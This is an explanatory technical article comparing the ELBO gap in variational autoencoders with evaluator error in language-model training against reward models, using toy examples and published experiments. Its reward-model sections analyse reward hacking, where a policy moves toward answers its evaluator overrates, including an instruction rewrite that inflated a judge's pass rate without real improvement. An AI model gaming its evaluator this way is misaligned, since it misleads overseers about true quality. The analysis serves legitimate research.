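# Closing the gap without reaching the target: from variational autoencoders to policies trained against evaluators

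## Two ways to close a gap

A variational autoencoder is a machine-learning model that describes data, such as images or text, using a smaller set of unobserved variables. Its natural training target is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data. For most models of interest, researchers can't compute the likelihood, so they train on a computable substitute that never exceeds its logarithm. The substitute can rise because the likelihood rises or because the gap between the substitute and the log-likelihood shrinks. Sometimes the gap shrinks because training has changed the model into one for which the substitute is more accurate but which describes the data no better.

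Training a language model often involves a similar substitution. Developers want good answers but cannot measure goodness directly, so they train on an evaluator's scores. Does this training push the model toward answers that the evaluator scores confidently, so that the evaluator's error shrinks while the answers get no better? The two substitutions look similar when written out, but they differ in a sign that determines which way an optimiser pushes.

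### Hidden variables and the evidence lower bound

Let x stand for one observed item, such as a small black-and-white image, and z for the hidden (or latent) variables behind it. A hidden-variable model generates x by first drawing z from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, and then drawing x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. In a variational autoencoder, a neural network called the decoder, or generative model, computes p(x|z). In an example from *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019), z is a list of normally distributed numbers, and the decoder turns it into one probability for each binary value in x.

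The probability of x under the whole model adds up the contributions of every possible z:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

This integral has no exact solution and no efficient estimate when it contains a neural network. The true posterior, p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), describes which z probably produced a given x, but it cannot be computed either, because its denominator is the same integral. A second neural network, the encoder, therefore approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(z|x). This is typically a normal distribution with independent components, whose mean and spread the encoder computes from x.

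A little algebra connects the pieces. Write E[ ] for an average over values of z drawn from q(z|x), and p(x,z) for the product p(z) p(x|z). Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging leaves it unchanged, and p(x) equals p(x,z) / p(z|x). Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) then splits the logarithm in two:

log p(x) = E[ log( p(x,z) / q(z|x) ) ] + E[ log( q(z|x) / p(z|x) ) ]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the approximate and the true posterior. It measures how far one distribution is from another, is never negative, and is zero only when the two coincide. The term before it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains only quantities that the two networks supply, so samples suffice to estimate it. Rearranging gives the identity on which everything else rests:

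ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

Training adjusts both networks to raise the left-hand side. Kingma and Welling list two benefits of this, that it approximately maximizes the likelihood and that it moves the encoder closer to the true posterior. They don't list a third effect, which is that the true posterior can also move closer to the encoder's approximation. The true posterior depends on the decoder, so this can happen when the decoder changes, even if the encoder doesn't.

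In a toy example, z is a fair coin flip and x is a single data point. The decoder gives x a probability of 0.8 if the coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails, so p(x) is 0.45. Suppose a crude encoder always assigns heads a probability of 50%. The true posterior probability of heads is 89%, and the mismatch creates a gap of 0.46 on the natural-log scale. We can close the gap by replacing the encoder with an exact one, or by keeping the crude encoder and switching to a decoder that gives x a probability of 0.4 whichever way the coin falls, which makes 50% the correct posterior.

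| Setting | log p(x), the target | ELBO | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original decoder, crude encoder | −0.80 | −1.26 | 0.46 |
| Original decoder, exact encoder | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| New decoder, crude encoder | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |

Both remedies close the gap completely and raise the ELBO, but the better encoder leaves the target unchanged, while the new decoder lowers it. If those two decoders were the only options and the encoder could not improve, training on the ELBO would select the worse model, in which the coin no longer affects x. When the hidden variables of a whole model carry no information about the data, researchers call this posterior collapse.

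The peak of the ELBO drifts away from the best likelihood wherever the KL term varies with the decoder's parameters, because at a peak the slope of the log-likelihood equals the slope of the KL term. In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani conclude that a uniformly loose bound can be better for learning than one that is tighter on average but uneven. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) found decoders in image models that had adapted to the encoder's limits.

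The log-likelihood is never below the ELBO, so an ELBO above the *old* log-likelihood still guarantees that the target has improved. In the toy case, the ELBO rose only to −0.92, below the old log-likelihood of −0.80, so the guarantee did not apply.

### Scores and true quality

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the preferred ones, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to produce responses that score higher. In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One system answered "Jacob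 Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person comparing them preferred the longer answer.

A learned reward model is one kind of evaluator. A second language model acting as judge, a human rater, or the policy's own confidence in its answer can do the same job. Whatever its origin, the score that stands in for true quality is a proxy reward. For any response y, define the evaluator's error as the score minus the true quality. Averaging over the responses that the policy produces gives the counterpart of the ELBO identity:

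average score = average true quality + average evaluator error

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the last term the signed proxy gap. Liu and colleagues instead subtract the score from the quality, which reverses every sign. The identity holds by definition for any evaluator, even one that assigns scores at random. The ELBO identity is more informative because its gap is a divergence, which cannot be negative.

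The evaluator's average error can change even when the evaluator stays fixed, because the average is over the policy's outputs. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | +4 |

A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has an average quality of 5.7, an average score of 6.3 and an average error of 0.7. If training moves all the probability to C, the score rises to 8, the quality falls to 4 and the error grows to 4. Moving it all to A would remove the error and improve the quality, but training to maximise the score would not favour this change because the score would drop to 6. The average error can also be zero when the evaluator scores every answer wrongly. This happens if the policy answers B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, because the positive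 and negative errors cancel. It can't happen with the ELBO gap, which has no negative contributions.

The autoencoder's objective, the ELBO, is the log-likelihood minus a gap that is never negative, so at equal likelihood a smaller gap always means a higher objective. The policy's objective is instead the quality of its answers plus the evaluator's error, which can be positive or negative. Among policies of equal quality, the one whose answers the evaluator overrates the most therefore has the highest objective.

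How strongly this favours overrated answers follows from a theorem of Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They study the common set-up in which training maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength λ, for departing from the starting model. (The penalty is also a KL divergence, but it measures distance from the starting model and has nothing to do with the ELBO gap.) For the ideal solution, the change in the average of *any* quantity equals its covariance, under the starting model, with exp(score/λ) divided by its mean. The theorem therefore applies to the evaluator's error as well. When λ is large and training is gentle, it gives approximately

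change in average error = [ Var(error) + Cov(error, quality) ] / λ

change in average quality = [ Var(quality) + Cov(error, quality) ] / λ

If error and quality are uncorrelated among the starting model's responses, both lines are positive, so the answers improve and the evaluator overrates them more than before. The signed error falls only if their covariance is sufficiently negative, meaning that the evaluator underrates good answers. Even then, the size of the error can grow. For example, an evaluator whose score is always half the true quality underrates answers by more as the policy improves.

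Even an unbiased evaluator can overrate the option that gets chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages about 0.85 purely because of selection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, for language models, the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimisation.

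### When the gap should shrink

A policy that simply maximises its score should thus tend to widen the evaluator's error. Shrinkage becomes the natural expectation under three conditions.

In one case, the objective is a lower bound on the target, as the ELBO is. Any gap between the two lowers the objective, which creates an incentive to shrink the gap. But the gap can still grow during training if the target rises faster than the bound.

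Another condition is that developers penalise uncertainty or error directly. Suppose they train on the score minus an uncertainty term U, which is at least as large as the evaluator's error, in either direction, on every output. The penalised score is then a lower bound on the true quality, at most 2U below it, and the policy gains by moving to outputs where U is small. The argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace part of the value that such agents lose to overestimates of the actions they choose, and prove that a valid uncertainty penalty eliminates that part. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the penalised estimate is, with high probability, below the one that an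 exact update would give.

All of this depends on U being valid. If U is too small where the evaluator is most wrong, the policy will still reduce U, but the error can stay the same or grow.

The remaining condition is that the evaluator is the policy itself. Suppose the policy answers a yes-or-no question one way with probability 0.6 and the other way with probability 0.4, and the score is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. The average score starts at 0.52, and training can raise it to 1 by making the policy always give its favourite answer. If that answer is correct, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 1 and the average error goes from −0.08 to zero. If it is wrong, accuracy falls from 0.4 to zero and the average error goes from 0.12 to 1. The policy's uncertainty disappears in both cases, but its error against the truth disappears only if the policy favoured the correct answer at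 the start, and the training signal contains no information about which answer is correct.

### Confidence, accuracy and tone

The word "confident" has several meanings in this literature, and a claim about one often turns into a claim about another. An evaluator is confident when the estimated uncertainty in its score is low, for instance because ten separately trained reward models give similar scores. It is accurate when its score is close to the true quality.

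In the time-series models of Turner and colleagues, the approximate posterior can look most certain where it is least accurate. Agreement among reward models doesn't protect against a mistake they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as developers average more models with a common bias, the resulting policy approaches the one that the biased average would have produced. Uncertainty penalties have a similar limit. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a cautious reward equal to the mean score minus a multiple of its variance, and they stress that the variance term is useful only if it tracks real uncertainty. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty.

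Tone is a property of the response, so a policy that learns to sound certain has not necessarily moved to responses that its evaluator scores with certainty, let alone correctly. The answer "Jacob Zuma" sounded confident but was out of date, while the hedged answer was correct, and the human preferred the hedged one. But Liu and colleagues note that verbose or stylistically exaggerated responses can score well with a reward model and poorly with people. An evaluator that gives extra credit for an assertive manner makes a positive error on assertive text, whether its uncertainty about the score is high or low.

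### What to ask of each case

These distinctions raise three questions about any system that trains on a substitute: what happened to the gap, what happened to the target, and which part of the system changed?

The gap and the target have to be assessed separately because neither determines the other. In the toy autoencoder the gap went to zero twice, once with the target unchanged and once with the target lower. The link is even weaker for policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of the usual training method, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. A mediocre answer that the policy already gives often can gain probability and keep a better but rarer answer from doing so for an arbitrarily long time. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score, the policy moves past it,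 and true quality rises faster than it would under a perfect evaluator. Because some errors help in this way, and errors on answers that the policy almost never gives hardly matter, the size of an evaluator's error is a poor guide to the damage it does.

The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. Pairwise comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes the measured error without changing which answers training favours. Wahi suggests reporting the change in the gap since the start of training, alongside the score and the true quality.

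A better encoder corresponds to a better evaluator, since in both cases the measuring instrument improves while the thing it measures stays the same. A decoder that changes the true posterior corresponds to a policy that changes its outputs. Wahi separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from the case where developers also revise the evaluator in response. In the second case, a smaller error might reflect the developers' repairs, the policy's drift, or both, and distinguishing them requires a test that holds either the evaluator or the policy fixed.

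One of Wahi's examples shows how these questions apply. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for a language model that looked for defects, and a judge model assessed the reasons it gave. After one rewrite, the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The precision of the defects found did not change. The gap therefore widened because the policy changed, through its instructions, while the target stayed the same. If the developers had looked only at the judge's pass rate, they would have recorded a large improvement. They needed a measurement outside the score to see that there was none.

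## A time-series model whose fitted parameters move to where the bound is tight

A few variational models are simple enough that the likelihood and the bound both have exact formulas. In 2008, Turner and colleagues used one of them to compare the parameters that maximise the bound with those that maximise the likelihood, and Turner and Sahani published a version of the study as a book chapter in 2011. The idea had a forerunner in David MacKay's 2001 note *A Problem with Variational Free Energy Minimization*, which the 2008 paper cites for a related example in mixture models. ("Free energy" is another name for the evidence lower bound, sometimes with its sign reversed.)

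### Two hidden chains and one observed sum

The model describes a time series with two observations, y(1) and y(2). Two hidden chains, each with one value per time step, underlie these observations, like two slowly drifting hums recorded by a single microphone.

x(k,2) = λ x(k,1) + noise of variance σx²

y(t) = x(1,t) + x(2,t) + noise of variance σy²

Here k indexes the chains and t the time steps. The parameter λ sets how strongly a chain's value persists from one time step to the next. When λ is 0, a chain's two values are unrelated, and when λ is near 1, they are almost the same. The first value of each chain has mean zero and variance σx²/(1−λ²), so the variance is the same at both time steps.

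All the noise is normally distributed, and sums of normal variables are normal, so the two observations have a joint normal distribution. Its covariance follows from λ, σx² and σy², which means the likelihood can be computed exactly.

The true posterior over the four hidden values is also normal, with two kinds of correlation. Values of the same chain at different times are correlated because the chain persists. Values of different chains at the same time are correlated because the observation constrains their sum, so if one is high, the other is probably low. Statisticians call this second effect explaining away.

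The study compared three approximate posteriors, which differ in the correlations they drop:

- The approximation factorised over time treats the two time steps as independent but keeps the correlation between chains.
- The approximation factorised over chains treats the chains as independent but keeps the correlation through time.
- The fully factorised approximation, known as mean-field, treats all four values as independent.

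In each case a formula gives the best approximation of that form for any parameters, so the whole gap comes from the missing correlations rather than from an imperfectly trained encoder.

### Learning λ alone

Suppose the true values are λ = 0.9, σx² = 0.19 and σy² = 0.43, and that training adjusts only λ. For the approximation factorised over time, the gap is

KL = ½ log[ (σy² + 2σx²)² / γ ], where γ = (1 − λ²) [ (2σx² + σy²)² − λ²σy⁴ ]

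The paper prints λ instead of λ² in the last term, but the determinant of the posterior covariance gives λ². With unlimited data from the true model, the average log-likelihood per series, apart from a constant, is

−½ [ log a + log b + 4.23/a + 0.63/b ], where a = σy² + 2σx²/(1 − λ) and b = σy² + 2σx²/(1 + λ)

The numbers 4.23 and 0.63 are the values of a and b at the true parameters. The figures below are worked from these formulas.

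| λ | Log-likelihood | Gap | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.789 | 0 | −2.789 |
| 0.5 | −2.135 | 0.180 | −2.315 |
| 0.735 | −1.715 | 0.471 | −2.186 |
| 0.8 | −1.600 | 0.610 | −2.210 |
| 0.9 (true value) | −1.490 | 0.960 | −2.450 |
| 0.95 | −1.574 | 1.311 | −2.885 |

The likelihood peaks at the true value, 0.9, but the bound peaks near 0.735. Training that starts at the true value therefore moves away from it. As it does, the log-likelihood falls by 0.225 and the gap between it and the bound shrinks by 0.489, so the bound rises by 0.264.

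The paper measures a chain's time-scale, or how long the hidden process's past continues to affect it, as −1/log λ. This is about 9.5 steps at the true value of λ and 3.2 steps at the fitted value, so a scientist who used this method to estimate the time-scale would get an answer that was too short by a factor of about three.

This happens because the approximation treats the time steps as independent, so it is exact at λ = 0 and gets worse as λ approaches 1. Lowering λ weakens the correlations that the approximation can't represent. The generative model changes to suit the approximation, whose form stays fixed.

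More data would not help. The gap does not depend on the observations, so each additional series adds the same gap, and the peak of the bound stays where it is.

### Why an even gap does less harm

The size of the gap does not determine the size of the error. At the true parameters, the gap is 1.06 for mean-field and 0.96 for the approximation factorised over time. Mean-field is looser by the same 0.099 at every value of λ. Because subtracting a constant from a bound doesn't move its maximum, both approximations give the same estimate of λ.

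Learning only the observation noise, with λ and σx² fixed at their true values, gives a stranger result. The estimates below are again calculated from the paper's formulas, with one parameter learned at a time.

| Approximation | Gap at the true parameters | Estimate of λ (true value 0.9) | Estimate of σy² (true value 0.43) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factorised over chains | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
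| Factorised over time | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Mean-field | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The loosest bound gives almost exactly the right observation noise, and the tightest gives an estimate more than twice too high.

Noisy observations give little information about how the chains share their sum, so explaining away weakens as σy² rises. This makes the approximation factorised over chains more accurate, so maximising its bound overestimates the noise. But noisier observations also make the posterior depend more on the chains' persistence. The approximation factorised over time therefore becomes less accurate, and maximising its bound underestimates the noise. (One passage of the paper swaps these two directions, but its formulas and reported biases agree with this account.) Mean-field is subject to both effects, which cancel near these parameter values.

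Turner and colleagues prefer a bound that is equally loose across parameter values because of these comparisons. How far the fitted parameter moves depends on how steeply the gap changes near the peak of the likelihood, relative to how sharply the likelihood is peaked. Even a steep gap moves it little when the data determine the parameter precisely.

Mean-field does well in the table because errors cancel, so the result doesn't support crude approximations in general. When Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise over many true parameter values, mean-field gave the best estimate of the observation noise over a fairly large region, but underestimated it where λ and the noise were small and overestimated it where they were large. For λ, the approximation factorised over chains was the least biased everywhere.

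An even cruder method replaces the approximate posterior with a single best guess for the hidden values. Its estimate of λ matches the mean-field estimate, but it cannot estimate the observation noise. Some setting of the hidden values reproduces the data perfectly, and with that setting the objective grows without limit as the noise variance shrinks towards zero. Variational methods avoid this because they average over hidden values, and the setting that fits perfectly has negligible probability.

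The advantage of mean-field also disappears when training adjusts λ and the observation noise together. For the same true values and the approximation factorised over time, the formulas give a bound that peaks at λ ≈ 0.07 and σy² ≈ 2.0. The fitted model has almost no memory, and noise accounts for 84% of the variance in its observations, compared with a true share of 18%. The gap falls from 0.960 to 0.004, which together with the higher bound would make training look very successful, but the log-likelihood falls from −1.490 to −1.880.

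Mean-field gives almost the same estimates. The approximation factorised over chains does better, with λ ≈ 0.79 and σy² ≈ 1.1, so here the tighter bound also gives the better estimates. The paper's survey of such pairs found that tightness is a useful but not an accurate guide to the best approximation. It also found that different true values can lead to the same estimates, so the bias cannot be corrected afterwards from the estimates alone. Learning all three parameters made the biases even larger.

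### Most confident where it is least accurate

In these models, the approximate posterior has low uncertainty when it is a poor approximation, so researchers can't rely on its uncertainty to warn them.

In *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani analyse a single chain with two time steps and no observations. The best fully factorised approximation gives each value a variance equal to 1 − λ² times the true one. That is 19% of the true variance at λ = 0.9 and 0.2% at λ = 0.999. The approximation becomes narrower as the dependence it ignores gets stronger.

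This happens because each factor uses only its neighbour's average and ignores the uncertainty around it. In effect, the approximation computes how uncertain today's value would be if yesterday's were known exactly. For a slowly changing process, that uncertainty is small even when yesterday's value is unknown.

A second example in the report replaces the continuous chain with one that has two equally likely states and a small probability of switching between them. If the switching probability is 1%, the report's equation for the best factorised approximation has a solution that puts about 99% of the probability on one state at both time steps, although the true probability of each state is 50%. The model is symmetric, so the choice of state is arbitrary.

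### What carries over to larger models

The toy model isolates one cause of error in the fitted parameters. The data are plentiful and come from the same model that training fits, and each approximation is the best in its family. Any remaining error must therefore come from how the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood varies with the parameters. The size of that error depends on the parameter values and on what else training adjusts.

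Similar distortions appear when training adjusts other features of a model. In one case from the technical report by Turner and colleagues, two hidden variables influence the observations along two directions, and the approximation treats the variables as independent. The approximation is most accurate when the directions are at right angles, so learning widens the estimated angle between them. If the true angle is 22.5 degrees and the observation noise is negligible, the estimate calculated from the model's formulas is about 40 degrees. Another case concerns how sparse the hidden variables are, meaning how often they stay near zero with occasional large values. The likelihood peaks at the true sparseness, but the bound peaks at zero sparseness, where the approximation is exact. The 2008 paper points out that researchers use fitted parameters to support claims such as "natural sounds are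 sparse", and this kind of bias could determine whether the parameters support the claim.

The toy model has only two time steps. Turner and colleagues expected longer series with more chains to produce larger gaps and biases, because the approximation would ignore more correlations in the posterior, but they did not test this. Hirt and Dellaportas (2018), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning for State Space Models using Variational Inference*, later simulated 30 series from a similar two-chain model, with λ = 0.9 and 100 time steps. Their method builds its approximation from weighted random samples called particles. With one particle it underestimated λ, as in the toy model, and the bias shrank as they increased the number to 10 and then 100. This is good evidence that the approximation caused the bias, because the model and data stayed the same.

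In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema proves that a more flexible family of time-series models needs a better approximation than mean-field to avoid excessive bias in the estimated process noise. So the case where the crudest approximation did best does not generalise even to other time-series models.

A related effect occurs in Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as the hidden variables. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that training effectively switched off 39 of 50 hidden units in one network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, prove that for a simple linear network the best mean-field approximation leaves at most one neuron active. If the prior over the weights is fixed, though,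 the likelihood of the data under the whole model cannot change, so training changes only the approximation.

We can't tell from the toy model how much likelihood a variational autoencoder would lose in the same way. The toy model has only three parameters, so any change that simplifies its posterior also makes its description of the data less accurate. A neural network decoder can change in many more ways, and some of them might simplify the posterior with little or no loss of likelihood.

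## Image autoencoders whose decoder adapts to the encoder

Cremer and colleagues measured how much the decoder adapts to the encoder in variational autoencoders for images, and how much this lowers the likelihood. They divided the gap into two parts, then compared models trained with different approximate posteriors.

### Two parts of the gap

An encoder can miss the true posterior because its family of distributions doesn't contain the right shape. The usual family, normal (or Gaussian) distributions with independent components, can't represent correlated hidden variables or a posterior with two peaks. An encoder can also pick a poor member of its family, because a single network has to serve every image. Write q for the distribution that the encoder outputs and q* for the best member of the family for that particular image. The gap is then

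log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ log p(x) − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ]

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. "Amortization" refers to spreading the computation needed for inference over the whole dataset. The time-series models had only an approximation gap, since exact formulas gave the best approximation.

To find q*, Cremer and colleagues optimised a separate distribution for each image instead of using the encoder. This is slow, so they used only 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from 3-bit CIFAR (small colour photographs reduced to one bit per colour channel).

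To estimate the log-likelihood, they calculated two lower bounds that are much tighter than the ELBO and took the higher one. The importance-weighted bound averages p(x,z)/q(z|x) over many samples, here 5,000, before taking the logarithm. Annealed importance sampling instead moves samples from the prior to the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions, without using the encoder. To check the second method, they simulated images from the trained models. The hidden variables behind a simulated image are known, which makes it possible to calculate an upper bound as well. The two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for CIFAR. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm.)

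### The same Gaussians, two decoders

For each dataset, Cremer and colleagues trained one model with simple Gaussians and another with a flexible approximation. The flexible approximation passes random draws through a normalizing flow (a series of invertible neural network transformations) and adds auxiliary random variables. They then fitted the best simple Gaussian to each model's true posteriors.

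| Dataset | Approximation during training | Estimated log-likelihood | Best ELBO with simple Gaussians | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Simple | −89.80 | −91.23 | 1.43 |
| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | −113.54 | 24.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simple | −97.47 | −100.53 | 3.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | −132.46 | 35.05 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Simple | −816.90 | −831.65 | 14.75 |
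| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | −820.56 | −861.62 | 41.06 |

Simple Gaussians fit the posteriors of the simply trained models far better than those of the other models. The encoders can't explain this, because each Gaussian was fitted from scratch to its image, and neither can the family of distributions, which was the same in both cases. The true posteriors must differ. They depend on the prior and the decoder, and the prior was fixed, so the two decoders must have learned different relationships between hidden variables and images.

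The comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't show how much each decoder changed during training. The decoder trained with the simpler approximation may have moved towards Gaussian posteriors, or the one trained with a flow may have moved towards complicated posteriors that the flow could represent. Either way, the decoder came to suit the approximation it was trained with.

This adaptation also explains why the amortization gap is often the larger part of the total gap. In the simply trained CIFAR model, it accounted for 37.47 of 52.22 nats, because the decoder had already removed much of the mismatch that the choice of family would otherwise have caused.

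### What the adaptation cost

On MNIST, the simply trained model had a gap 23.17 nats smaller than the flexibly trained one when both used simple Gaussians, and its log-likelihood was only 0.86 nats lower. Its log-likelihood was 0.06 nats lower on Fashion-MNIST and 3.66 nats higher on CIFAR. In the time-series model, by comparison, learning λ alone lowered the log-likelihood by almost half as much as it reduced the gap.

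These figures are rough, because Cremer and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and the CIFAR result is based on only 100 images. The likelihood estimates are also lower bounds, which may be looser for the model with the more complicated posterior. Neither model was trained on the likelihood itself, so the comparison can't show how much better an exact method would have done. It does suggest that switching to a flexible approximation would have gained little.

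The training schedule also affected the shape of the posteriors. The ELBO includes a term that rewards the approximate posterior for being spread out, and the main experiments introduced this term gradually, which is called entropy annealing. Without annealing, even the flexibly trained models had nearly Gaussian posteriors. The best simple Gaussian came within 2.73 nats of the log-likelihood on MNIST, compared with 24.60 with annealing, and within 2.92 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 35.05. Removing annealing barely changed the log-likelihood of the simply trained MNIST model and lowered that of the flexibly trained one by about 0.6 nats, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered both by more than five nats. A flexible approximation therefore doesn't guarantee a complicated posterior, and a smaller gap can accompany a worse model.

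A smaller gap can also accompany a better model. Cremer and colleagues trained MNIST decoders with zero, two and four hidden layers, approximating the posterior with a simple Gaussian each time. The approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.83 and then 1.63 nats, while the log-likelihood rose from −100.52 to −84.78 and then −82.19. A larger decoder can model the data in more ways, so training can more easily find one with simple posteriors.

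All these likelihoods come from training images, and larger decoders were more prone to overfitting. In an extreme case, Cremer and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 digits. As training went on, the likelihood of the training data rose and the gap almost vanished, even with simple Gaussians, but the model's performance on new digits got worse.

### When a simpler posterior is free

The likelihood constrains the distribution of the data but not the meaning of the hidden variables. Models with equally good likelihoods can therefore have very different posteriors, which Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) call underspecification in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*.

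For example, suppose that z is a standard normal variable and each data point is |z| plus a little noise. Since z and −z produce the same data, the posterior has two peaks. The decoder could replace |z| with Φ⁻¹((1 + Φ(z))/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This function generates the same distribution of data, so the likelihood is unchanged. But it always increases with z, so no two values of z give the same output, and the posterior is simpler.

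Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, tested data of this kind. Training with simple Gaussians produced a model that had single-peaked posteriors and still described the data well, but its hidden variables lost distinctions that the original model made. If z is a patient's condition and x is the symptoms, the new model merges two conditions that cause the same symptoms.

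Yacoby and colleagues also prove that a model with the wrong data distribution achieves the best ELBO when two conditions hold. First, simple Gaussians fit the true model's posteriors badly for a large share of the data. Second, no alternative decoder describes the data well and gives simpler posteriors. They conjecture that serious damage requires both conditions. In their tests, models that met only one learned the data distribution well.

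In one example, two hidden variables produce two correlated measurements through a linear decoder. An unrestricted decoder could rotate the hidden variables to make them independent in the posterior without changing the data distribution, but the decoder in this example can't make most rotations. The true model has a loss of 0.532, all of it from posterior mismatch. The model with the lowest loss, 0.196, misses the correlation between the measurements, which is the main feature of the data.

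Flexible decoders can fail as well. Yacoby and colleagues tested one case with points scattered around a figure-eight traced out by a single hidden variable, z. Near the crossing, a point could have come from two distant values of z, and this is true of every continuous way of tracing the curve. They started half of their training runs at the true parameters to rule out poor optimization as the cause of a failure, but the model with the highest ELBO still distorted the curve. Training with a 20-sample importance-weighted bound reduced the distortion. In another test, on points along a spiral, training the noise variance jointly with the networks on the ELBO gave an estimate of 0.020, twice the true value of 0.010.

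These tests mostly used one hidden variable and two-dimensional data. With a second hidden variable, the figure-eight model reached a better ELBO and had simpler posteriors. Cremer and colleagues' image models had 50 hidden variables, which may be why the decoder's adaptation did so little harm. However, Yacoby and colleagues warn that the two conditions are hard to check on real data.

*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) treats the adaptation as a handicap. In its toy example, each data point is z² plus noise, and the decoder is a cubic polynomial that could represent z² exactly. With a Gaussian encoder, the decoder becomes almost a straight line and gets the data distribution wrong. An increasing function of z could generate the same data, as in the |z| example, but no cubic polynomial matches that function exactly, so the error depends on the decoder's limits as well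 as the encoder's.

Premkumar and Lucioni's remedy was an encoder based on a diffusion model, which can represent complicated posteriors. In the toy case it still learned nearly Gaussian ones, and on images an ordinary variational autoencoder reconstructed its inputs slightly better for a given amount of information in the hidden variables. They mention possible causes other than the encoder's shape, including errors in sampling and in measuring the information, but their experiments don't show that removing the Gaussian restriction makes image models better.

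### When the adaptation helps

Because many decoders fit the data equally well, a preference for simple posteriors can select a useful one. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out what it selects when the decoder adds very little noise. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix whose columns describe how the output changes when each hidden variable changes slightly. The true posterior is then approximately normal, and its covariance is the noise variance times (JᵀJ)⁻¹. Its components are independent exactly when the columns of J are at right angles, meaning that each hidden variable changes the image in its own separate direction. With the best possible encoder, the bound is approximately

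ELBO ≈ log p(x) − [ Σ log ‖column k of J‖ − log |det J| ]

The bracket is never negative, and is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. For two hidden variables whose columns meet at an angle α, it equals −log sin α, which is 0.69 nats at 30 degrees and 0.14 at 60. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed the formula on a fixed decoder with non-perpendicular columns. As the noise shrank, the ELBO approached the penalised likelihood rather than the likelihood itself.

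The penalty helps if the real causes of variation also act in perpendicular directions. On simple computer-generated pictures, the best model's hidden variables had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with the true horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. Distorting synthetic data so that the true directions were no longer perpendicular made recovery worse. The authors suspect that their choice of datasets contributed to their success. The proof also assumes as many hidden variables as observed values, which is not true for images.

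Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tried removing the preference by replacing the simple Gaussians in a β-VAE (a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on one term of the ELBO) with a normalizing flow. They measured disentanglement, or how well each hidden variable matches a single real factor. On one standard measure, the average over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on the three-dimensional scenes of 3DShapes. All five measures fell on both datasets, so the model with the better approximation had less interpretable hidden variables. This agrees with the theory, but the flow adds parameters as well as flexibility, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the cause.

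### Improving the encoder without moving the decoder

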